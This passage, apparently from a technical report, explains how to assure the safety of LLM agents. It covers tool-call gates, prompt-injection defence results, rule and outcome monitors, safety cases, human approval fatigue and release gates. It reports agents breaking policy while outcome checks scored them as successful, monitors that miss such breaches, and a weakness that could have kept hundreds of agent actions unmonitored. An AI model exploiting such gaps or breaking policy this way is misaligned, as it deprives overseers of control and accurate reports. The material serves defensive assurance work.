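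A version with contracts learned from recorded attacks reduced the rate to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues tested those contracts on the same attacks they had learned them from. The 5.3% is the fairer figure, though it may still be too low. The lists of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference answers, and a real shop would not have such answers for its own customers. The researchers also counted every blocked attack as stopped, because a replay cannot show what an agent would do after a block. In 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no harmful tool call, so a gate on tool calls had nothing to reject.

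In the GPT-4o runs, ContrAgent without the learned contracts cut the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. A classifier that looked for injected text cut the attack success rate to 8.0%, but the agent completed only 41.9% of ordinary tasks.

### Single calls and whole traces

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The shop could write a rule that runs when the agent calls issue_refund, checks whether the amount exceeds 100 dollars, and if so asks for confirmation. That format suits R2, which depends only on the pending call. R1 is harder because the gate must find an earlier approval for the same order and amount.

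Li and colleagues tested how much this matters with their own system, VIGIL, which can link values across calls. They compared it with AgentSpec, Progent (which turns a policy into a list of permitted calls), and Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge. Of the 152 recorded runs, 72 broke a rule.

| System | Violations found, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Model judge | 48 | 5 |
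| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The 95.8% recall and 89.6% precision given earlier come from VIGIL's counts. The comparison favours VIGIL because its developers built the test set around violations that depend on the order of events or on values shared between calls. On AgentDojo cases, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL scored 94.2% on the combined measure of precision and recall, and AgentSpec scored 91.9%. All four systems checked recorded runs, so the results measure detection, not whether an agent recovers after a block.

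VIGIL errs mainly by missing actions inside scripts and by enforcing badly translated rules. In one case, the translation of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar left out the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment.

### Conditions that allow no trade-offs

Some gates add several warning signs into one risk score. Suppose the shop gives a missing approval a weight of 0.45, an outdated order record 0.30 and an unusual amount 0.25, and blocks a refund when the total reaches 0.6. A refund whose only warning sign is a missing approval scores 0.45, so the gate lets it through.

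*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) takes these weights and this threshold from a software vendor's example and proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract instead. The agent may act only if every mandatory condition holds. For instance, the action must be within its limits, the information must be current, and a qualified reviewer must be available if the action needs review. A condition that nobody could check counts as failed, and a good result on one condition cannot make up for a bad one on another.

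Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no checks where any one can fail while the others pass, the score and the contract always agree if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. In the shop's case, that means a threshold of 0.25 or less, at which any one warning sign blocks the refund.

Zabolotnii then tested both the score and the contract on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed changes to files, 87 of them faulty. With the vendor's settings, the score let through 80 of the faulty changes. The contract let through 7, and none after Zabolotnii improved its checks on the same cases. But a score with the best possible settings made the same decisions as the contract. A model from another company then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks, and both methods let through 35 of the 79 faulty ones. The checks were meant to detect some of those faults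 but not others. Requiring every condition to hold prevents trade-offs, but it cannot make up for missing or weak checks.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege is an old security principle that gives each component only the permissions its task requires. The refund agent's credentials would work only for the current customer's orders and only up to 100 dollars. These limits also guard against what Surapani and colleagues call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own broad authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Without them, a customer might persuade the agent to refund another person's order.

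Progent flagged 47 of 80 harmless runs because the policies rarely listed every safe command, path and argument. A complete list is realistic for the refund agent, which has three tools with a few arguments each, but probably not for an agent that can run any command.

Separation of duties means that nobody both proposes and approves a sensitive action. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. In the shop, the agent would propose a refund, the gate would approve or reject it, the payment code would pay it, and the finance manager would review the log. In Jing's system, an approval works only once and only for the exact content that the gate checked. An approval for 42 dollars would therefore not cover a payment of 90 dollars or a second payment of 42 dollars. The payment code would need one exception,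 for a retry with the same idempotency key, because otherwise a lost reply could leave a customer without a refund.

Jing tested the design on an agent with access to a computer's files and commands. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time without protection, 30.8% with the gate and its related checks, and 7.7% with the addition of a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can change on the computer. Jing partly modelled the sandbox's effect, but a rerun of 66 of the attacks on the real sandbox gave a similar rate of 7.6%. In all these figures, Jing cautiously counted every request for human approval as granted.

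The full system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed changes in a smaller area than the gate did. Developers might avoid some of these refusals by aligning the two sets of limits.

The approver also has to be independent of the requester. If a second agent approves refunds but the first agent can influence what the second one reads, the first may in effect be approving its own requests.

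### When the gate asks a person

A person who approves a refund adds protection only if they examine it first, and there is evidence that people often do not. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users fail to examine them.

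A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the blog Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Hightower (2026) gives the same two overall rates. Anthropic was evaluating its own product as it prepared to make the classifier the default, so an independent test would be valuable. The classifier missed 116 commands, which is too many for actions nobody can undo.

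Users may approve requests for reasons other than inattention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. Of these, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a user cannot tell from a request to run a setup script what the script will do.

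The shop can ask a person for approval less often and provide better information when it does. Most of the 15 systems compared in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) request approval for single commands or calls. If the refund agent makes three calls in each of 1,000 sessions, that approach produces 3,000 requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking forbidden actions first, automatically allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can reverse them and how much damage they could do.

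For the refund agent, the gate would block any refund without a matching approval, and allow lookups and small approved refunds. It would send claims above 100 dollars, and payments whose outcome is uncertain after a timeout, to the finance manager. If these made up 5% of sessions, she would get 50 requests instead of 3,000.

Each request should include the order, the amount, earlier refunds and the reason for asking. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes linking a request to earlier actions so that the reviewer can see their combined effect. This would help if a customer had already received three refunds of 90 dollars and the agent proposed a fourth. The shop could also occasionally mix in simulated requests that the manager should refuse, with no real payment attached, and measure how many she refuses.

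Reviewers also need enough time. Under Zabolotnii's scheme, if no qualified reviewer can answer before the deadline, the agent must wait or stop rather than treat silence as approval. An approval lapses if the order, the amount or the policy changes before the agent acts.

### What the guarantee depends on

A gate controls only the calls that reach it. If the refund agent had a second payment tool, or a general command tool with access to the payment provider's key, it could make payments without being checked against R1. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access be checked. As with complete logging, this means that only the code behind issue_refund may hold the provider's key, and that refunds staff issue from a separate screen must either pass through the gate or be excluded from the claim.

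The gate must also finish its check before the payment is sent, and the call that runs must be identical to the one it checked. Even a correct rule can fail when two calls arrive at once. If the agent proposes two 42-dollar refunds on order 1187 at the same time, each satisfies R5 when the gate checks it alone. The gate therefore has to process refunds on the same order one at a time, or reserve the money for each refund before it checks the next call.

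A gate that checks actions before they take effect can make the wrong decision if the facts it receives are wrong or incomplete. In Jing's first implementation, simultaneous writes to the log lost about 10% of records with two writers and 31% with eight. A gate relying on that log could allow a second refund because the record of the first was missing. After Jing added a lock that made the writers take turns, the log lost no records in the test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

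When the gate cannot decide because the order record lacks earlier refunds or the rule file is missing, it has to refuse the payment or refer it to a person. Jing deliberately broke such parts of the system, and the system refused to act in 87.5% of the tests. The shop should run similar tests on its own gate and make sure the agent cannot edit the gate's code, rules or stored approvals.

If all these conditions hold, the gate is guaranteed to block every refund that would breach the written form of R1. The assurance case must list the conditions as assumptions, and someone still has to show that the written form matches what the finance manager meant.

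## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

The evidence behind the gate's guarantee for R1 is scattered and includes a list of who holds the payment provider's key, a sample of approvals that staff checked by hand, example traces, test runs and last month's sessions. An assurance case sets out how these pieces support a claim, so the finance manager can look for the weakest piece.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

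A claim is a statement about one deployment that is either true or false. Evidence is anything a reviewer can inspect, such as a trace, a test result or a list of credentials. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones. An assumption is something the argument relies on but has no evidence for.

Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Petrochemical plants are among the facilities that must submit one to their regulator (Sujan, 2016). *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend safety cases for road vehicles, railway electronics and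 the management of radioactive waste.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers designed safety cases for deterministic systems built to a specification, which AI agents are not. The structure still works, because a claim can limit a behaviour to at most 1% of sessions instead of ruling it out entirely. Frequent changes to the model or the policy are harder to accommodate.

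### A small case for R1

The shop's main claim could be that, in the deployment with the gate, the agent never pays a refund without an earlier approval for the same order and amount. It would argue that an unapproved refund could go out in only four ways: the formal rule is wrong, the gate fails to apply it, a payment bypasses the gate, or the gate reads a false record of approvals. The claim follows if the shop can rule out all four.

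| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal rule matches the finance manager's rule | Her verdicts on example traces, including one approval followed by refunds on two orders | A kind of order that no example covers |
| The gate blocks every call that breaks the formal rule | Tests of the gate, including a missing rule file and two calls at once | A change to the gate's code after the tests |
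| All of the agent's payments go through the gate | The list of key holders; a monthly comparison of traces with the provider's ledger | A second tool that can pay, or a leaked key |
| The gate reads an accurate record of approvals | A sample of approvals that staff compared with the policy; tests with outdated data | An approval that staff withdrew but the record still contains |

The evidence in the four rows differs in strength. If staff find no errors in a random sample of 300 approvals, the error rate is probably below about 1%, but this is not enough to justify the word "never". The shop can weaken the main claim to match the sample, or keep "never" and state as an assumption that approvals are accurate.

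Three hundred clean runs of the agent without the gate do not belong in this case, because they support a different claim, about what would happen if the gate failed. The case should also state that it excludes refunds that staff issue on their own screen.

### Four checks on 456 telecom runs

Huang examined how well several kinds of evidence about the same agent combine. His study, a single-author preprint from October 2026, uses the 456 τ²-bench telecom runs mentioned earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the customer. It also uses 20 rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide, two of which needed repair after a human audit.

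He added four checks one at a time, in the order a company might adopt them.

| Check | What it looks for | Runs flagged | Running total flagged by any check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | A wrong final result | 231 | 231 |
| Rule checker | A breach of any of 19 rules | 338 | 391 |
| Grounds check | An action or statement without support in what the agent had seen | 117 | 401 |
| Outcome-trained monitor | Early signs that a run will fail the outcome check | 183 | 407 |

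The rule checker's figures leave out the twentieth rule, which bans combining text with a tool call, because the agent broke it in 452 runs.

The outcome check needs to be combined with other evidence because it can pass runs in which the agent broke policy. In one run, the agent looked up a suspended phone line and read that its contract had ended. The policy forbids restoring such a line, but the agent restored it after the customer had paid an overdue bill, then transferred her to a human colleague. The outcome check required only the transfer, so the run received a full score. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

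In another run, the agent broke none of the rules but still made a bad decision. It checked a customer's usage twice, saw both times that she had used 8.7 of her 15 gigabytes, and told her she had plenty left. It then sold her another gigabyte for 2 dollars. It followed the rules, which required it to check her usage, obtain the price and sell no more than 2 gigabytes, but its own readings contradicted the only reason for the sale.

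A grounds check is meant to find such faults. In the full method, a program keeps a map of the run that links each action to the observations that support it. If a later observation overturns an earlier one, everything that relied on the earlier one loses its grounds. Suppose the refund agent reads that a customer paid 42 dollars, and a second lookup corrects this to 24. The check would then flag a refund of 42 dollars, but R1 alone would allow it if the approval was also for 42 dollars.

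Huang replaced this map with two fixed tests. Under the first, an agent could announce that a fault was fixed only if a diagnostic had returned a healthy result after the agent's last change. Under the second, it could sell extra data only after reading that the allowance was used up. The agent failed the first test in 112 runs and the second in 5. Of these 117 runs, 71 had passed the outcome check.

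The other checks were also simplified stand-ins for published methods, so the study tests a way of combining evidence, not the accuracy of those methods. A second, separately written rule checker gave the same results as the first on every rule and run, but both were based on the same interpretation of the rules, so the match shows only that the code was consistent.

The number of rule violations also needs careful interpretation. Of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check, 160 (71%) broke at least one of the 19 rules. But 307 of the 540 violations in the whole collection involve four rules that the checker applied using information about the customer's fault that the agent never received. A customer might still reasonably expect the agent to diagnose the fault, but missing a diagnostic step is a different kind of error from restoring a line after reading that its contract has ended.

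### Keeping a ledger

To prevent readers from treating all these results as equivalent, Huang enters each requirement in a ledger, together with the deployment it concerns and the kind of evidence that would be enough. He distinguishes four types of claim:

- An exact claim covers every run of a deployment, under stated assumptions. A gate can support one.
- A suite claim covers only a named set of runs. It requires the rule to have applied a minimum number of times without a violation.
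- A risk bound limits the probability of a violation for a stated mix of tasks, with a stated confidence. Only an upper bound can support a safety claim.
- A descriptive claim reports a statistic, such as the share of failures a monitor detected. It does not establish that the agent meets a requirement.

Each requirement then has one of three statuses. It is established if the evidence meets the agreed standard for that deployment. It is addressed but not established if a method in use can check it but the evidence falls short, for example because the agent broke the rule or the rule rarely applied. It is unaddressed if no method in use can check it.

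| Requirement in the telecom study | Deployment | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rules, such as identifying the customer before changing an account | No gate | Established for the 456 runs | Each applied in at least 83 runs, with no violations |
| The other 13 rules | No gate | Addressed, not established | At least one violation of each |
| No restoration after the record shows an ended contract | With a gate | Established, if the gate's assumptions hold | The gate refuses every such call |
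| No restoration of a line whose contract has really ended | Either | Unaddressed | None of the checks can see whether the record is right |
| A limit on the probability of breaking any rule in real use | Either | Unaddressed | None of the checks can supply such a limit |

Even an established requirement covers only what its wording states. The agent checked usage before all 181 sales of extra data, so the rule requiring that check is established for the suite. Those sales include the run in which the agent sold data to a customer who had plenty left, because the rule requires only that the agent check usage before selling.

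The four checks left 49 runs unflagged, but this is not evidence that the agent behaved properly in them. Each check looks for one kind of failure, so all four would miss a different kind, such as misleading a customer by choosing which true facts to mention. The last two checks flagged 16 of the 65 runs that the first two had left unflagged, and a fifth might flag some of the remaining 49.

The residual consists of these 49 runs, the requirements that are not established, and the requirements nobody has written down. New checks can reduce the number of requirements that are not established. For example, R5, the cap on total refunds, was unaddressed until the refund shop added earlier refunds to its records. Discovering a new requirement makes the ledger look worse because it adds an unmet entry, even though the shop knows more than before.

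### Two rules for adding up evidence

The first rule is that a bound on bad outcomes gives no bound on rule-breaking. Let F be the event that a run fails the outcome check and V the event that the agent breaks a rule. Some violations occur in runs that fail the outcome check. The others are corrupt successes, which we can call B. Therefore

Pr(V) ≤ Pr(F) + Pr(B).

Suppose the shop has shown that at most 1% of refund sessions end in the wrong state. An agent that always pays before approval could meet that bound and still break R1 in every session, because the rate of corrupt successes, Pr(B), could be as high as 100%. If a separate review of traces shows that at most 2% of sessions are corrupt successes, the limit on violations is 3%. With 97.5% confidence in each bound, the shop can have at least 95% confidence in the total. Further outcome tests can reduce only the 1% bound.

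The shop can also add bounds for several rules. Suppose three test series, one each for R1, R2 and R5, have each shown with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule in at most 1% of sessions. The chance that it breaks any of the three in a session is then at most 3%. The shop can be only 85% confident in that figure, since any of the three bounds could be wrong. The calculation doesn't require violations to be independent, but all three series must concern the same deployment and the same mix of orders. If one series of 299 independent runs contains none of the three violations, the shop can treat breaking any of the three rules as a single event and keep the 1% bound at 95% confidence.

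The second rule is that checks trained on the same labels count as one piece of evidence. The outcome-trained monitor and the outcome check both flagged 161 runs, whereas unrelated checks with the same flag rates would both have flagged about 93. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the monitor had learned from the outcome check's verdicts and could only reproduce them. It detected none of the 30 forbidden restorations. When Huang trained it on labels for the rule against restorations instead, it detected 22 of them, though 42 of its 64 alarms were false. In a second set of runs, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the outcome-trained monitor detected none of 22 restorations, while one trained on rule violations detected all 22.

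By comparison, the rule checker and the outcome check flagged 178 runs in common, close to the 171 expected if the two checks were unrelated. These expected numbers are only a rough guide because they were calculated as if repeated attempts at a task were independent.

In the refund shop, it is easy to overlook that the gate and the monthly rule checker both use the formal version of R1. If that formula wrongly accepts one approval for refunds on two orders, the gate will allow the second refund and the checker will report no violation. A clean report is therefore not evidence that the formula is right. The finance manager's verdicts on example traces are better evidence because they don't come from the formula.

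### Why a gate's guarantee does not transfer

Huang replayed the telecom runs through a gate, which rejected all 30 forbidden restorations. The requirement is therefore established for the gated deployment but not met without the gate. The model is the same in both cases and would presumably attempt the same restorations. If a company switched the gate off during maintenance and still cited the guarantee, it would be claiming a violation rate of zero for an agent that usually breaks the rule.

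Evidence about the ungated system does not carry over to the gated one either. In the recorded run with the suspended line, the agent restored the line and then transferred the customer. The gate blocks the restoration, and nobody knows what the agent would do next. It might explain the refusal properly or tell the customer that her line is working. The replay stops at the blocked call, so the ledger has no evidence on the other 19 rules for the gated system.

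The same problem affects the shop's R3 and R4. Suppose the shop found missed confirmations in 1% of sessions before it installed the gate. An agent confused by a refusal may miss more confirmations, so the shop can't add the gate's zero rate of R1 violations to that 1% and claim that the gated agent breaks either rule in at most 1% of sessions. It has to repeat those tests with the gate running.

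Other changes can also invalidate parts of the case. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that an agentic system may change while people are still analysing it. He proposes tracking assumptions so that a change invalidates the claims that depend on them, and measuring how long this takes. If the shop gives its agent a voucher tool on Monday and nobody reviews the case until Friday, the claim that all payments pass through the gate may have been false for four days. Zabolotnii notes that an assurance case organises evidence but does not control a running system, so somebody has to decide in advance which failed assumptions should stop the agent.

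### The Nimrod safety case and its critics

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the company QinetiQ in an independent role. The case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

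The review found two failures that could recur in any assurance case. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems had also left many hazards "Open" and "Unclassified" and did not disclose how many when it handed over the work, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The refund shop would repeat the first mistake if it treated a year without complaints as proof that the agent keeps R1, and the second if its summary for the finance manager listed only the established requirements.

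Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety", in which safety cases were too long, obscure and remote from the people who operated the aircraft. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that his review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and making them short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk and home-grown.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), as probably the best-known critic of the safety case method. One of her main objections is confirmation bias. People whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

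Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins regard confirmation bias as a credible risk, but reject the claim that engineers always write the case at the end of development. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, thinks Leveson gives too much weight to Nimrod and too little to the benefits others reported. He agrees that rigorous evidence is missing, since major accidents are rare and nobody can easily show that a document prevented one. One participant in the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both safety-case and other regimes, and sees no systematic bias among the assessors. This is only one person's impression, and whether safety cases reduce accidents remains unproven either way.

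Engineers can still guard against the bias, for example by writing counter-arguments into the case, as in the last column of the table for R1. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, builds on this idea. Engineers must investigate every reason for doubt, called a defeater, and either refute it, change the case or record it as a remaining doubt.

Assurance 2.0 also assesses evidence by how much more probable it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By that standard, the finance manager learns a great deal about R1 from an outcome check on orders that the policy rejects, but nothing from one on legitimate refunds.

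Another remedy is to have the case challenged by someone who gains nothing if it succeeds. The Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent company is not enough, because the review found that representatives of QinetiQ, the company appointed, had been "lulled into a false sense of security". The shop's reviewer should therefore choose which traces to read and which defeaters to test, instead of working from the developers' summary.

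*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that methods such as multiplying scores for the separate parts of a case give trustworthy measures of confidence in the whole in practice. Proponents usually support these methods with an example that gives a plausible answer, not a controlled test. The bounds in the previous section, by contrast, come from counted runs under stated assumptions.

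### How AI developers use safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies developing the most advanced models use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal did not cover businesses that build products on those models, such as the refund shop. That year, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for arguing that a model is not capable of serious cyberattacks. Such an argument would not help the shop, because its agent has to be capable of paying refunds, so the shop's case has to rest on the gate and on how the agent behaves.

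OpenAI has moved closer to requiring such documents of itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In these runs, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models show new and complex behaviour at each level of capability.

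OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment, and recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each assurance case, and any of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for the case in their performance reviews. These measures give people inside the company a reason to take the case seriously, but they do not provide an independent challenge to it.

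OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited internet access, and resumed it on 1 October. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system that bear on an assurance case, from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. In the ledger's terms, the claim that the repairs work is addressed but not established for anyone outside OpenAI.

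OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced by 18 November. The company also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify how those limits would be enforced.

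## Approving releases and changes

An assurance case for the refund agent will almost certainly list some requirements that the evidence does not show the agent meets, so somebody has to decide whether the shop may use it anyway. The shop must make the same decision on a smaller scale whenever it changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the refund policy.

### Who decides what

The lead developer presents the case, starting with the requirements that are not established. Suppose 300 test orders with the gate running produced no violations of R1, R2 or R5, but 4 customers got no confirmation. That is 1.3%, which is above the 1% limit the head of customer service had set.

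A reviewer who did not build the agent then challenges the case. She can ask for more traces, dispute an assumption or require another test, and the developers have to answer in writing.

Next, the owner of each rule accepts or rejects the remaining risk. The finance manager cannot waive the limit on missed confirmations, because R3 belongs to the head of customer service. He accepts the 4 misses on condition that his staff receive a daily list of refunds without a confirmation. The finance manager adds that the agent may pay only while the gate is running, that refunds must stay below 50 dollars for the first month, and that the approval lapses after three months. Somebody must be able to check each condition. For example, the payment code can enforce the condition about the gate by refusing any call that the gate has not passed.

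The shop then records the exact deployment, the evidence, the objections and answers, the accepted risks and who accepted them, and the conditions. It should also keep the objections that the reviewers overruled. If the agent later fails in a way that one of those objections described, the record will show that the reviewers knew of the risk.

Reviewers should spend little time on questions that a program can settle. Under Koch and Wellbrock's test, a requirement suits a gate if the system can observe the event before or as it happens, the rule is precise enough to automate, and the system can intervene in time without defeating the task. If any of these conditions fails, the fourth question is whether someone can reconstruct the evidence afterwards.

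| Requirement | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R2, no refund above 100 dollars | Gate | The amount is in the proposed call |
| R3, a confirmation after every refund | Check of the finished trace | A gate has no call to block, but the trace shows the omission |
| "Escalate difficult cases appropriately" | Human review | People disagree about what is appropriate |
| The model's provider does not train on customers' complaints | Choice of provider, before release | The shop can neither observe the training nor reconstruct it |

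Koch and Wellbrock derived the test from 24 sources and illustrated it with an invented purchasing agent, so nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions. It does explain why turning a vague rule into a gate tends to block legitimate work.

### An internal audit in five stages

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a well-known process for this kind of internal review in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). The process draws on auditing in aerospace, medical devices and finance, and is called SMACTR after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

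| Stage | Work and main documents | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product team states its requirements and principles; auditors assess who could suffer harm | The boundary of the deployment and the list of losses |
| Mapping | Auditors identify who built what, interview them and begin a failure analysis | The owners of R1 to R5 and the hazard analysis |
| Artifact collection | Auditors check that the documentation is complete | The contracts, traces and list of key holders |
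| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail, then rank risks by likelihood and severity | Tests with rejected orders, lost replies and hostile complaints |
| Reflection | Auditors and engineers agree a plan to reduce the risks; auditors write the report | Conditions on the release, or a refusal |

The process can end in a decision not to build the product. Raji and colleagues apply it to two invented projects, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens families for child abuse. The booth could go ahead after changes such as more varied training data and a way for users to opt in. The screening tool might stall or never go ahead, because a wrong result could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

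They also borrow from the medical device industry the design history file, a collection of documents that lets someone reconstruct the key decisions in a product's development. They warn that a checklist of yes-or-no questions encourages people to tick boxes. A reviewer of the refund agent would learn more by asking "How did you test what happens when the order record is out of date?" than by asking "Did you test for outdated data?"

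SMACTR needs some adaptation for agents. It requires a description of the training data, which a company using another developer's model usually cannot supply. Its test results describe the system at the time of the audit, but an agent may change every few weeks. Raji and colleagues call their process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and acknowledge that fast, iterative development is hard to audit.

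### Scenario gates and average scores

A release gate is a rule that stops a new version from going live if its test results fall short. It acts once per version, unlike the gate on tool calls. The simplest release gate compares average scores. In Song's example of how this can fail, a release raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance boundary, such as the rule against leaking personal data or making unauthorised changes.

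Suppose the shop tests 1,000 orders, and its policy rejects 100 of them. The old version handles 860 orders correctly and the new one 910. If the regression means a drop of four percentage points on the rejected orders, the new version wrongly pays four more of those but handles 54 more of the others correctly. The average rises by five percentage points, but the finance manager would still refuse the release.

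Song therefore sets a separate threshold for each scenario, a type of situation such as "the policy rejects the claim". Each scenario contains several test cases, and a case passes only if all of its three to five trials succeed. Every case must pass for rules about safety, authority and abstention, while the threshold for ordinary quality might be 95% of cases. If a checker's result is inconclusive, the trial counts as a failure under a safety rule, but under a quality rule it is left out and reported separately.

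An agent could pass the safety scenarios by referring every customer to a person, so Song also limits unnecessary refusals and escalations. In Song's invented product-review case, the agent escalates 10 of 20 harmless reviews. A prompt change cuts that to 3, but the agent now approves 3 of 20 reviews that contain personal data. The average improves, but the release gate blocks the change. Song says this pattern is common in practice.

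Developers run the tests in stages to save money. Before merging a change, they run 5 to 15% of the test collection, including every safety scenario. Before release, they compare the new version with the current one on a protected set of cases that nobody may use for tuning. If a developer inspects a protected case to find a bug, it moves to the ordinary tests and a new case replaces it.

### What "100% over k trials" means

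A 100% safety threshold is a stricter test when it covers more trials. The table gives the chance that an agent passes with five trials per case, assuming that all trials are independent and have the same violation rate.

| Violation rate per trial | 1 case | 20 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | Under 0.01% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 95% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |

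Meeting the threshold on one case is almost no evidence of safety. Five clean trials are compatible with a violation rate of up to 45% on that case, and three with a rate of up to 63%. With 20 cases, the release gate will catch a fault that occurs in one trial in ten, but more than a third of agents with a 1% violation rate would still pass. These figures assume that trials are independent. Repeated trials of one case are not, so the gate gives less protection than the figures suggest.

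An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 trials would fail a 200-case gate 63% of the time. Each new test case makes a 100% pass rate harder to reach, so a team under pressure has a reason to write fewer. Song partly counters this by requiring developers to keep every case that came from a past failure and forbidding them to drop a failing case to get a release through.

The threshold is a sensible rule for stopping releases, because the shop should not ship a version that it has just seen pay without approval. The assurance case should record a pass as "no violations in 20 cases with five trials each", not as "100% safe". The guarantee for R1 still has to come from the gate on payments.

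The 95% quality threshold is stricter than a 95% success rate in single trials. If all cases are equally hard, an agent that succeeds in 95% of single trials passes all five trials on only about 77% of cases. It needs to succeed in about 99% of single trials to meet the threshold.

### One manifest for everything that can change

Song observes that most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that owns it. The agent can behave differently without any change to its code when a provider retires a model, another department revises a policy, or a supplier changes the format of its data.

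The release manifest is a single versioned list of everything deployed together, including the contracts, prompts, model identifiers, tool definitions and the instructions for any model judge. The shop should add the version of its gate. The manifest matters because components that work individually can fail in combination. If the model, prompt, tools and policy each have an old and a new version, there are 16 combinations, and the shop may have tested only the all-old and all-new ones.

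When the policy changes, the shop should update the contract first, then the test scenarios, then the agent. Suppose the finance manager lowers the limit in R2 from 100 to 80 dollars. If the gate changes before the prompt, the agent may promise a customer 90 dollars, and the gate will then block the payment. The shop should therefore release the gate and prompt changes in one manifest.

At least part of the assurance work should be repeated when an item in the manifest changes, the provider gives notice that it will retire a model, a violation occurs in live use, the kinds of claims customers make change markedly, or an approval reaches its end date. The shop can look for unannounced changes by running the same small set of test orders every day.

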